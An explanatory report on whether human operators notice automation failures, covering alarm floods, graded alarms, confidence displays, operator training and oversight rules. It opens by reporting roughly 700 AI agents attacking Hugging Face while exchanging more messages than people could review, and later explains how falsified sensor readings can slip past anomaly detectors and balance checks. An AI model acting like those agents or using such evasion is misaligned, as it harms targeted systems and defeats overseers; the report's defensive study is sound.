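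No one could have kept up by reading what the agents wrote. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). At ten seconds each, 70,000 items would take one person about 24 eight-hour days to read. At Hugging Face, a language model that sorts security alerts helped to reveal the break-in, and AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

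Most of the information about what OpenAI noticed, and when, comes from OpenAI itself. It asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack, but not the warnings in May, June and early July or the two days in which OpenAI finally worked out what had happened.

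## Which alarms and displays help people notice?

Someone who relies on an AI agent's own account of its work may know only what the agent reported, not what it did. On March 28, 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a similar problem with an indicator light. The plant lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators, the pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water kept escaping through it.

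The valve's light in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier. Other cues included a hot drain pipe, falling reactor pressure and water collecting in the sump beneath the reactor, but the operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to stop the leak, by BTW Media's account. The commission also blamed poor training and the operators' own decisions.

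A display should therefore show the measured state of the equipment. In its summary of the accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that a "command to close" is not an adequate substitute for the valve's position. This means putting a switch or sensor on the valve itself and displaying its reading beside the command. Software can then raise an alarm if the valve has not moved within a few seconds of the command. This requires buying, wiring and maintaining an extra sensor.

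A display also has to show the quantity operators need to know. No instrument at Three Mile Island measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. The measured level in that tank was high while the reactor was losing water, which misled the operators into cutting back the emergency water supply.

### An alarm every 2.4 seconds

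On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain properly, and eventually overwhelmed the pipework leading to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas.

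Operators had about five hours between the first disturbance, caused by a lightning storm, and the explosion. According to the summary, the screens gave them no overview of the process, and too many alarms made their response less effective. HSE's later guidance, *Better Alarm Handling*, reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If an operator needed 30 seconds to read an alarm, judge it and act, the two would have needed more than an hour to handle all 275.

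In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. Floods happen because one fault has many consequences. A pump that stops may set off alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature throughout a plant. Each alarm may be correct, but the one that identifies the cause may be anywhere in the list.

Two documents guide most industrial alarm design: EEMUA 191, first published by an association of equipment users in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2, which followed in 2009. IChemE, drawing on both, defines an alarm flood as starting when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when there are fewer than five. According to ABB, which makes control systems, EEMUA 191 recommends less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. At Milford Haven, there were about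 250 alarms every ten minutes. EEMUA 191 also recommends giving only about 5% of alarms high priority and 15% medium priority.

ISA-18.2 requires every alarm to call for a timely response, so engineers should not configure an alarm that needs no action from the operator (Siemens, 2021). They can also group alarms that follow from a single fault, or suppress those that mean nothing while a unit is shut down. But a suppressed alarm may be needed in a situation the engineers did not foresee.

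Meeting an average target does not make alarms useful. Before explosions killed two people at an Australian gas plant in 1998, operators there routinely ignored alarms, which arrived 300 to 400 times a day, according to HPOG, which publishes guidance for the oil and gas industry. One incident at the plant produced 8,500 alarms. A table of typical targets from Emerson, a supplier, lists a target of fewer than 288 alarms a day per operator, with action needed only above 432. If one operator handled all the alarms at the gas plant, the usual rate would have been below that threshold.

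The target for alarm floods has a similar weakness. IChemE (2021) gives the target as less than 1% of the reporting period spent in flood. One per cent of a year is about 88 hours, and a plant could meet the target even if all those hours fell during emergencies.

### False alarms and missed alarms

People respond less often to alarms that are often false. In an experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995), students worked on a main task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell which alarms are true. When three quarters of alarms are true, someone who answers three quarters of them at random will ignore about a quarter of the real emergencies.

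False alarms may also slow down the people who do respond. David Getty, John Swets and colleagues (1995) had people respond to warnings while doing a tracking task, and they responded more slowly as the share of true warnings fell. The alarms in both experiments were far more reliable than many real ones. When failures are rare, even a very good monitor may give a hundred false alarms for each true one, as the base-rate example showed.

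When people know that an alarm sometimes misses failures, they check the raw data more often, which leaves less time for other work. In two experiments by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens (2006), with 32 and 24 participants, people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an imperfect alerting aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks.

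Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and assuming all is well when it is silent "reliance". A follow-up study by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced both, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. Presumably, operators who stop believing an alarm may also stop trusting its silence. The results suggest that designers can't simply choose between a compliance problem caused by false alarms and a reliance problem caused by misses.

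Experienced staff do not always react this way. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that American air traffic controllers received at work, warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. They can check an alert against the aircraft on their screens, whereas the students in the Bliss experiment had little other information.

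Emailed alarms are easier to ignore than a horn. *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), an interview study of how companies monitor running systems, found that three participants had begun to ignore automatic emails about possible anomalies because of false positives. Pilots in the cyber-attack experiments switched off systems that kept giving false alerts.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has more than one level, so that the operator can respond to strong evidence at once and to weak evidence when there is time. The monitor described earlier catches 95 of 100 failures in a million checks and gives 9,999 false alarms. If it gave a red alarm only above the stricter threshold, and an amber alarm otherwise, the red alarms would include 80 failures and about 830 false alarms. The amber alarms would include the other 15 failures and about 9,170 false alarms.

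| Alarm | Real failures | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 | About 830 | About 1 in 11 |
| Amber | 15 | About 9,170 | About 1 in 610 |

An operator who investigates only the red alarms does less than a tenth of the work and catches 80 of the 95 failures the monitor found. Grading the alarms gives the operator some of the information that a single-level alarm leaves out, but it doesn't make the monitor more sensitive.

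Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014) compared how people responded to graded and ordinary alarms while also doing a second task. Participants trusted and complied with the graded alarms more, and did better on both tasks with them. Being able to check the raw data helped both groups catch more problems, but only those with ordinary alarms did worse on the second task when they could check it.

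The drawback is that operators have good reason to ignore amber alarms, which are false 609 times out of 610, yet those alarms include 15 real failures. A degradation may also stay at amber for a long time before it turns red. NHTSA's question about Tesla's toned-down visibility warning concerns the same trade-off.

### Displays of confidence and validity

A display can show how reliable the system is at the moment instead of grading the alarm. For example, it can show a confidence score or mark a doubtful sensor. Operators can't tell from the system's average reliability whether its current advice is wrong.

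In a study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006), 30 instructor pilots flew a moving simulator. An aid based on a neural network advised them how to respond to ice on the wings or tail, and its advice was sometimes wrong. All the pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, but half also saw its confidence, updated during the flight. The pilots who saw it had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

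A confidence display can also give people a reason to look away. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers ride in a simulated self-driving car in snow, with or without a continuous display of how well the car could cope. Drivers with the display took over faster on average when they had to, but spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away may be sensible when the display is right, but if the car fails while the display shows high confidence, the driver may be less likely to see the hazard in time.

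A display is only as reliable as the test that determines what it shows. The Turkish Airlines altimeter, for example, treated −8 feet as a valid height. A machine-learning system can also give a high confidence score to a wrong answer, especially when the input is unlike its training data.

An attacker can defeat a confidence display by supplying plausible false readings, from which the software may calculate high confidence. An attacker who controls the screen or the link to it can also replace the score. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, warns that attackers could use machine learning to falsify data in ways that hide an attack from anomaly detectors. They could also cause false alarms until operators stop taking real ones seriously. The brief recommends protecting a plant's historian, the database of past readings, because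 an attacker could use it to learn what normal operation looks like.

### Transparency

Transparency is the degree to which a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and how reliable it currently is. For instance, a transparent autothrottle display might have shown the Turkish Airlines crew that the autothrottle had reduced power to idle because of the false radio height.

In a 2024 review of experiments in *Human Factors*, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir found that transparency had a promising effect on people's understanding of the situation and their performance, without adding to their workload. But most performance measures count accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice, so performance can improve even if people don't catch more failures.

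In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from an aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. When the aid was more transparent, they decided faster and more accurately, with less workload. Transparency also kept them from rejecting too much good advice from the less reliable aid. But it did not make them less likely to accept bad advice from the more reliable aid, the situation in which operators usually miss failures.

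Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. To help operators notice a problem, an explanation has to give them something they can check against evidence from outside the system. For example, an operator who can inspect a sensor can check an explanation that cites its reading, but can't test one that merely sounds reasonable.

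### A tank that does not add up

A display can also show how readings ought to be related. The clearest example is mass balance, the relation between a tank's flows and its level. After the Milford Haven accident, HSE recommended that overview screens include mass and volume balances where appropriate, because these would make it easier to see when a vessel is filling with no matching outflow.

Suppose a tank has straight sides 3 metres high and a base of 25 square metres, and the screen shows these readings:

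| Reading | 10:00 | 10:30 | Alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow (m³ per hour) | 40 | 40 | Above 50 |
| Outflow (m³ per hour) | 25 | 25 | Below 10 |
| Level (m) | 2.00 | 2.02 | Above 2.80 |

No reading is near its alarm limit, but they can't all be true unless water is escaping. In half an hour, the tank gains

(40 − 25) × 0.5 = 7.5 cubic metres

which should raise the level by 7.5 / 25 = 0.30 metres. The screen shows a rise of 0.02 metres, or 0.5 cubic metres, so 7 cubic metres are missing. If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, their errors together explain at most 0.65 cubic metres.

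The balance shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The level reading may be false, in which case the water is really at 2.30 metres and will overflow at 11:40 without setting off the level alarm. Alternatively, the inflow may be 26 cubic metres an hour, the outflow may be 39, or the tank may be leaking 14 cubic metres an hour. A second level gauge would narrow this down. If it read 2.30 metres, the first gauge would probably be wrong. If it read 2.02, the operator should look for a leak or a bad flow meter.

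Few operators will do this arithmetic every half hour, so the display has to do it for them. One design from research on ecological interfaces, which show the physical laws of a process, draws inflow as a bar above the tank and outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining the ends of the bars. The line slopes when the two flows differ, which means the level should be changing, and an operator can see at a glance if it isn't.

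Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Kim Vicente (1997) had a handful of people run a simulated system of two water tanks almost daily for six months. Those with a display of this kind noticed faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately than those whose screen showed only the state of each component. The study had too few participants to establish the size of the benefit. Catherine Burns and colleagues (2008) found a similar advantage with licensed nuclear operators, but mainly in events that the plant's procedures did not cover. The new displays made little difference in more familiar events.

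These displays need more sensors than conventional ones. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson (2004) described the problem in the title of their experiment, *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis with an Ecological Interface*. If a plant has no outflow meter, for example, the software can calculate the outflow from the inflow and the level. The three numbers will then always agree, even when the inflow or level reading is wrong.

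In the tank example, an attacker who can falsify both the inflow and the level could show an inflow of 26 instead of 40, which would match the false level exactly. An attacker who can falsify only the level has to work slowly. If the operator ignores discrepancies of up to 1.3 cubic metres an hour, the combined error of the two meters, the attacker can hide a rise of about 5 centimetres an hour. Starting from a level of 2 metres, the tank would overflow in about 19 hours.

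Software can catch some slow attacks by adding up small discrepancies over time, but ordinary meter errors also add up and eventually cause false alarms. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes judging a detector by how much damage an undetected attacker could do for a given average time between false alarms. This measure is useful to operators because a detector that misses only harmless attacks may be good enough.

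### What makes a second source independent

Crews in earlier experiments caught false data by checking it against a height printed on a chart or lights beside the runway. These checks worked because the attack did not affect the chart or the lights. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty did not catch the error because it compared two figures that had come to depend on the same instruments.

Suppose each of two level gauges gives a false reading 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are false only once in 10,000 readings. But if both signals travel over the same network, and an intruder controls that network 0.5% of the time, both can be false at least once in 200 readings. That is 50 times as often, and better gauges would hardly change the rate.

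To protect against faults, the second gauge should have its own sensor and power supply and preferably work on a different principle. To protect against attacks, its signal also has to reach the operator by a path the intruder can't alter, and it can't share a network, display software or passwords with the first gauge. A simple gauge on the side of the tank meets these conditions, but another window on the same control-room screen doesn't, even if it shows a different sensor.

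When two sources disagree, people can tell that one is wrong but not which, and each disagreement takes time to investigate. A third source costs more but allows a majority vote, which fails if an attacker controls two of the three. People also have to compare the sources, and in Hewlett's water experiment most participants never got up to look at the tank. A dedicated panel showing the independent reading beside the ordinary one would probably have helped more than a reminder to check.

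### Why plants seldom use AI to detect attacks

Machine learning seems well suited to finding sensor readings that don't fit together. A detector can learn from records of normal operation how hundreds of sensors vary together, predict their next readings and raise an alarm when the actual readings differ too much. But plants rarely use such detectors. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting industrial systems to find out why.

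The practitioners said that after an alarm sounds, they coordinate the operators' response, find the cause and later analyse the data to improve the alarm rules. They often struggled with these tasks, especially finding the cause. A detector that adds another unexplained alarm therefore adds to the work they already find difficult.

Fung and colleagues also found practical barriers. Many plants collect limited data, so a model has little to learn normal operation from, and practitioners had little trust in vendors' technology. An earlier poster on the project, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), also lists regulatory requirements and a lack of technical capability. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common each barrier is. The interviewees included engineers, vendors and consultants, so their answers may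 differ from those of operators on shift.

Distrust of vendors may be justified. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes research in which a disturbed wireless connection changed message timing enough to trigger false alarms in systems that look for unusual timing, because such systems can't distinguish radio noise from an intrusion. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of AI tools that sort alerts for analysts in office security, also concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than anyone has validated them in real operation.

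Researchers have tried to make the alarms easier to diagnose by using attribution methods, which estimate how much each sensor or actuator (a device that acts on the process, such as a valve or pump) contributed to an alarm. This is hard because the effects of a false reading spread. If an attacker falsifies a tank's level, the controller may change the pump speed, and the most unusual reading may then come from a flow sensor elsewhere.

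*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested eight attribution methods on more than 200 attacks in a simulated chemical plant. A combination of methods outperformed any single one. But the methods were less accurate early in an attack, when the operator most needs help, and for actuators with only two states, such as the relief valve at Three Mile Island, which was either open or shut.

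A researcher quoted in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM says it is crucial for AI in industrial security to give operators insight into how it reaches decisions. The transparency experiments suggest that this insight may not be enough to make operators reject a wrong diagnosis. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which practitioners can see how a model behaves. If a pilot used a plant's own data, staff could also count the false alarms and stage known faults to check how often the system identifies the right sensor.

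## Does training help people notice?

Staff who stage faults to test a detector can also use them to train operators. Training can improve four of the six steps from cue to action: looking, judging the cue abnormal, finding the cause and acting. It can't improve the other two, creating a cue and putting it on a display. The table shows which steps each of four kinds of training should improve.

| Training | Step it should improve | Why |
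|---|---|---|
| Telling people that failures or attacks happen | Judging the cue abnormal, finding the cause | They expect more trouble and can think of more explanations |
| Letting people experience failures | Looking | They learn what happens when they don't check |
| Teaching cross-checking | Looking, judging the cue abnormal | They know which second source to consult and what it should show |
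| Keeping up manual skill | Acting | They can take over, and may also sense that the system is responding oddly |

### Told or shown

Telling people about a system's limits is the easiest training, but on the test track, drivers who were explicitly told the car's limits still hit the obstacle. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared telling people about failures with letting them experience some. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group but raised no alarm for two of the other group's ten faults.

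Everyone then supervised the system for another 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Only told about failures | Had also experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first silent failure | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second silent failure | 22% | 18% |
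| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Only 23 students' results counted, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap at the first silent failure. The gap closed at the second failure, presumably because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first.

However, students who had learned that the alarm could stay silent were no more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses than the other group. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Participants then checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard about failures, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid was silent. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who accepted it tended to have checked less.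 Trainers may therefore need to stage a failure of every function that operators rely on.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with 88 students on a version of the same simulation. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. All 88 then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

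Five of these 11 students had opened every reading they needed in order to reject the diagnosis. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. A course in cross-checking therefore has to teach people what the readings should be as well as where to find them.

Experiencing a failure of the right kind made people in these experiments much less likely to accept wrong advice. Some still did, so in that sense Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, was right to conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. It is less clear how long the benefit of experiencing a failure lasts, because the experimenters tested people within hours of it. People also have a strong reason to keep checking an aid that misses one fault in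 five, but may gradually stop if it fails only once a year.

### Practice with surprises

Airline pilots practise failures in simulators, but they often know which failure is coming. Annemarie Landman's group at Delft University of Technology, which also worked on the icing experiment, tested whether unpredictable practice works better. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-propeller aircraft. Ten knew what would fail and repeated each failure several times before moving on. The other ten did not know what each failure would be when they first met it, and its timing and other details kept changing.

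All the pilots then flew a new scenario in which one engine lost 60% of its power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, but only two of the others did.

Pilots whose practice had been unpredictable noticed the failing engine no faster than the other group, but they responded differently. Both groups took just over 20 seconds on average to name the engine, and all the pilots said afterwards that they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control. Those with unpredictable practice used less power at low speed, which helped them keep control with one weak engine.

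Another test in the experiment resembled a falsified-data attack. After take-off, the gap between the true airspeed and the lower displayed airspeed grew by one knot every second. Pilots took about two minutes on average to identify the problem, and the type of practice made no significant difference. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that unpredictable practice with engines and rudders teaches pilots to question an instrument, though with ten pilots in each group it could have missed a moderate benefit.

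Practice may help people recognise a failure if they experience how it develops. In an experiment by Landman (2023), some pilots flew a simulated aircraft into a stall themselves, while others started from a paused situation and had to recover at once. Those who had flown into the stall scored higher on a test of recognising stall cues, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Such practice might have helped the crew of Air France 447, who never identified their stall.

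### Ten minutes at the controls

Operators can also keep in practice if the automation occasionally hands a task back to them. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three 30-minute sessions, using the same kinds of task as the 1993 complacency experiments. Halfway through, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures took it over. Both arrangements improved monitoring afterwards.

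The ten minutes may have refreshed people's knowledge of the gauges. But participants also dealt with malfunctions during that time, so they may simply have come to expect more of them. Handing tasks back and forth between the operator and the automation also adds work and can leave the operator unsure which is in control.

In the icing experiment, pilots flying by hand noticed the problem only slightly sooner, if at all. Manual skill probably helps more with taking over than with noticing.

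To hand a task back only to people who monitor poorly, someone has to know which failures they missed. The experimenters knew because they had created the failures. In everyday use, a supervisor would have to plant some failures to find out who misses them.

### A briefing before the Istanbul Strait

The most encouraging result on warning operators about attacks comes from a ship-simulator experiment. In *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026), 61 certificated seafarers took a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait on a full replica of a ship's bridge. Some received a briefing on cyber-attacks beforehand, and others received a routine one. During the passage, the experimenters spoofed the satellite navigation.

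The group briefed on cyber-attacks reported being more suspicious and noticing odd behaviour in the equipment more often. Eye tracking showed that they relied less on the main electronic display and checked other sources more. They scored higher on a combined measure of performance, and a larger share made a safe passage. Recordings of brain activity also suggested that they were more vigilant.

Noticing and suspicion were self-reported, and people who have just heard about cyber-attacks may be more willing to say that they noticed one. The eye tracking and performance scores are stronger evidence. The briefed group did the cross-checking that the officers of the Royal Majesty neglected. However, each participant made only one passage, which included an attack, so the experiment can't show how often a briefed crew would suspect equipment that was working properly.

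It also can't show whether a briefing would help against an attack months later. A briefing can teach officers how to check a position and make them expect an attack that day. They may remember how to check, but their expectation of an attack will probably fade. Suppose a briefing leaves an officer as wary as someone who has seen one attack in ten voyages. After 100 more voyages without an attack, that becomes one in 110, so the expected chance of an attack on the next voyage falls from 10% to below 1%.

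The result is therefore a good reason to brief crews who are about to enter an area of known interference, but only weak evidence that an annual course would work. To test a course, researchers could add spoofing to a routine simulator session six months after it, without warning the crews.

### Sixteen pilots and eight controllers

A French and Israeli trial did hide the attacks in what looked like a routine simulator session, though its training came immediately beforehand. The two countries' civil aviation authorities ran it with Israel's cyber directorate and ASL Airlines France. *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* (Eymoz, Geslain and colleagues, 2023) describes eight two-person crews flying a Boeing 737 simulator from Lyon to Bergamo. All the crews first studied a file on the aircraft's rudder system, which disguised the trial's purpose. One group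 also studied a file on cyber-attacks, without an instructor.

The crews then met five attacks:

- A controller's screen showed the aircraft 500 feet below its true altitude.
- A false message told the crew to enter a lower aircraft weight.
- The fuel gauges showed the amount of fuel rising.
- The satellite position drifted during the approach.
- A false terrain alarm sounded when the crew could see the runway.

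One of the crews that had studied the cyber-attack file mentioned cybersecurity once. Otherwise, nobody in either group suggested an attack, even in the debriefings. The researchers observed and filmed the crews and found no clear difference between the groups, although with eight crews they could have detected only a very large one. All the crews landed safely. They dealt correctly with the drifting position and the terrain alarm, which had alerts and procedures, but did not clearly identify the fuel problem, which had no alert or procedure.

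Eymoz and colleagues also conclude that the simulator session itself made pilots more aware of cyber-attacks, but this is based on the opinions of the 12 pilots, out of 16, who answered a survey afterwards. Two thirds of them said they were more aware of how attacks affect flight safety, and more than 90% said they were more aware of the need to report possible attacks. Nobody tested whether the pilots would recognise another attack.

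In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Maria Hagl and colleagues measured how well eight Swedish air traffic controllers identified attacks and asked for their opinions. After a practice run, the controllers heard a short briefing and handled simulated traffic for 25 minutes. They then watched a training video and did another 25 minutes. The attacks included duplicate aircraft, false altitudes and aircraft that ignored instructions. Controllers gained up to 100 points for correctly identifying an attack and lost 100 for a wrong answer or for none within eight minutes. The researchers adjusted the scores for difficulty.

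The average score rose from −391 to −199, and seven of the eight controllers improved, but no controller scored above zero in either run. Hagl and colleagues conclude that training significantly improves controllers' ability to respond to attacks. They acknowledge, however, that the improvement might have come just from repeating the exercise, since there was no group that skipped the video.

The exercise also differed from ordinary work because the controllers knew that attacks were coming, and each aircraft that appeared had a 40% chance of being part of one. In real traffic, an aircraft that ignores instructions is far more likely to have a radio fault than to be part of an attack. One controller said it was hard to stay vigilant at work for something that almost never happens.

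### Fake guns in real bags

Planted test failures are one way to make a rare event less rare. The best-known example is in airport security, where screeners look at X-ray images of bags, nearly all of them harmless. Software called threat image projection (TIP) occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The software records a hit if the screener reports the item and a miss if the screener lets the bag pass, and then reveals that the item was fictional. The screener looks at the image again without the item, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

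TIP lets managers measure a screener's hit rate, which they couldn't otherwise know because nobody counts the real weapons that get through. The figure is imprecise at first. If a screener has caught 40 of 50 projected items, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%.

TIP may also improve detection by making targets less rare, because people miss more of them when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that letting people correct their last answer removed much of this effect in an easier search, so some of the misses were probably hasty key presses. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, people missed targets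 mostly because they needed stronger evidence before reporting one, and short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced the misses.

The method has limits even at airports. It tests screeners only on items in the image library, and screeners may learn to recognise pictures that look pasted in. It also doesn't test whether someone then searches the bag properly. A tester has to carry a banned item through the checkpoint to check that.

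Planting fake failures in a running plant or aircraft is riskier than testing baggage screeners this way. A screener who is fooled delays a bag for a few seconds, but an operator who sees a false low pressure reading might open a valve. The test would have to end before the operator could act on it, which rules out testing for slow degradation. Operators might also dismiss a real failure as another test, and an attacker could use the test software to put false readings on a control-room screen.

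A simulator or a copy of the display avoids these dangers, but operators then know they are being tested. Planted errors would be easier to use with people who check an AI system's written output. A manager could mix in answers known to be wrong, as long as someone removes them before the output is used.

### The cost of suspicion

Planted tests may help operators catch more real failures by making them quicker to report anything odd, which also produces more false alarms. In the earlier example, an operator who considered misses and false alarms equally bad caught 37% of failures and raised about 8 false alarms per million checks.

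Suppose a supervisor plants a failure in one check in 50, and the operator treats planted failures like real ones. By the same formula, the operator reports a failure once the evidence is about 50 times likelier under a failure than under normal operation, down from about 10,000 times. The operator then catches 84% of real failures but gives about 1,500 false alarms per million genuine checks. Excluding planted failures, only about 1 alarm in 19 is real, compared with about 4 in 5 before planting began.

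People may also stop using a system that works. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) names false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, one wrong diagnosis lowered students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The students kept checking nearly everything. This didn't measurably slow them down, but each check took only a mouse click.

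Distrusting a working instrument can be dangerous. The crew of China Airlines 006 lost control partly because they disbelieved three working attitude indicators that agreed with one another. Eymoz and colleagues warn that training pilots to think of cyber-attacks could lead them to blame attacks for ambiguous problems, even though real attacks are unlikely. The false warning in the experiment by Gontar and colleagues seems to have led some pilots to turn in the wrong place.

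Trainers can limit this problem by including ordinary faults and systems that are working normally in their exercises, and by counting false alarms as well as misses. They can also teach a quick check for people to do before acting on a suspicion. A ship's officer who doubts the GPS can compare it with the radar in a minute or so, and loses almost nothing if the GPS was right. A pilot who doubts the landing guidance in fog may have to abandon the approach to be safe, and so needs stronger evidence or a better second source.

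## Should safety depend on a person noticing?

Even well-trained operators with good displays miss some failures, so designers and regulators have to decide how much a system should rely on its operator to notice them. Many rules make operators responsible for noticing failures, but few require evidence that operators can do so.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, policing or running a power grid. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

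- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it, including to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use.

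None of this applies yet. The first of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a few days before that date, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the start date at December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, a year later than the original date in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

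Article 14 doesn't specify what share of failures an overseer should catch, or how a provider would prove that overseers can catch them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle such a requirement. Technical standards were supposed to set out what companies should do and what authorities should check, but the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, which the European Commission gave as its reason for proposing the delay. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since most of the students whom Bahner and colleagues had only told about failures still missed the first silent one.

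Much of the evidence on missed failures comes from aircraft and cars, which fall largely outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to them. EU aviation regulators must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components.

Since 2019, a US rule, 14 CFR 121.544, has required airline pilots who are at the controls but not flying to monitor according to the airline's procedures. It doesn't require evidence that they can do so. A separate rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1302, requires the manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely perform the tasks involved in using its cockpit equipment, but it sets no minimum detection rate.

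UN Regulation 171, which many countries outside the United States apply, requires cars with driver assistance to check that the driver is engaged and to give warnings if not. These checks monitor drivers' hands and eyes, so they would not have caught the test-track drivers who hit an object they were looking at. In the United States, NHTSA has dealt with the problem after crashes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the agency's finding that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with more prominent alerts and additional checks. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate.

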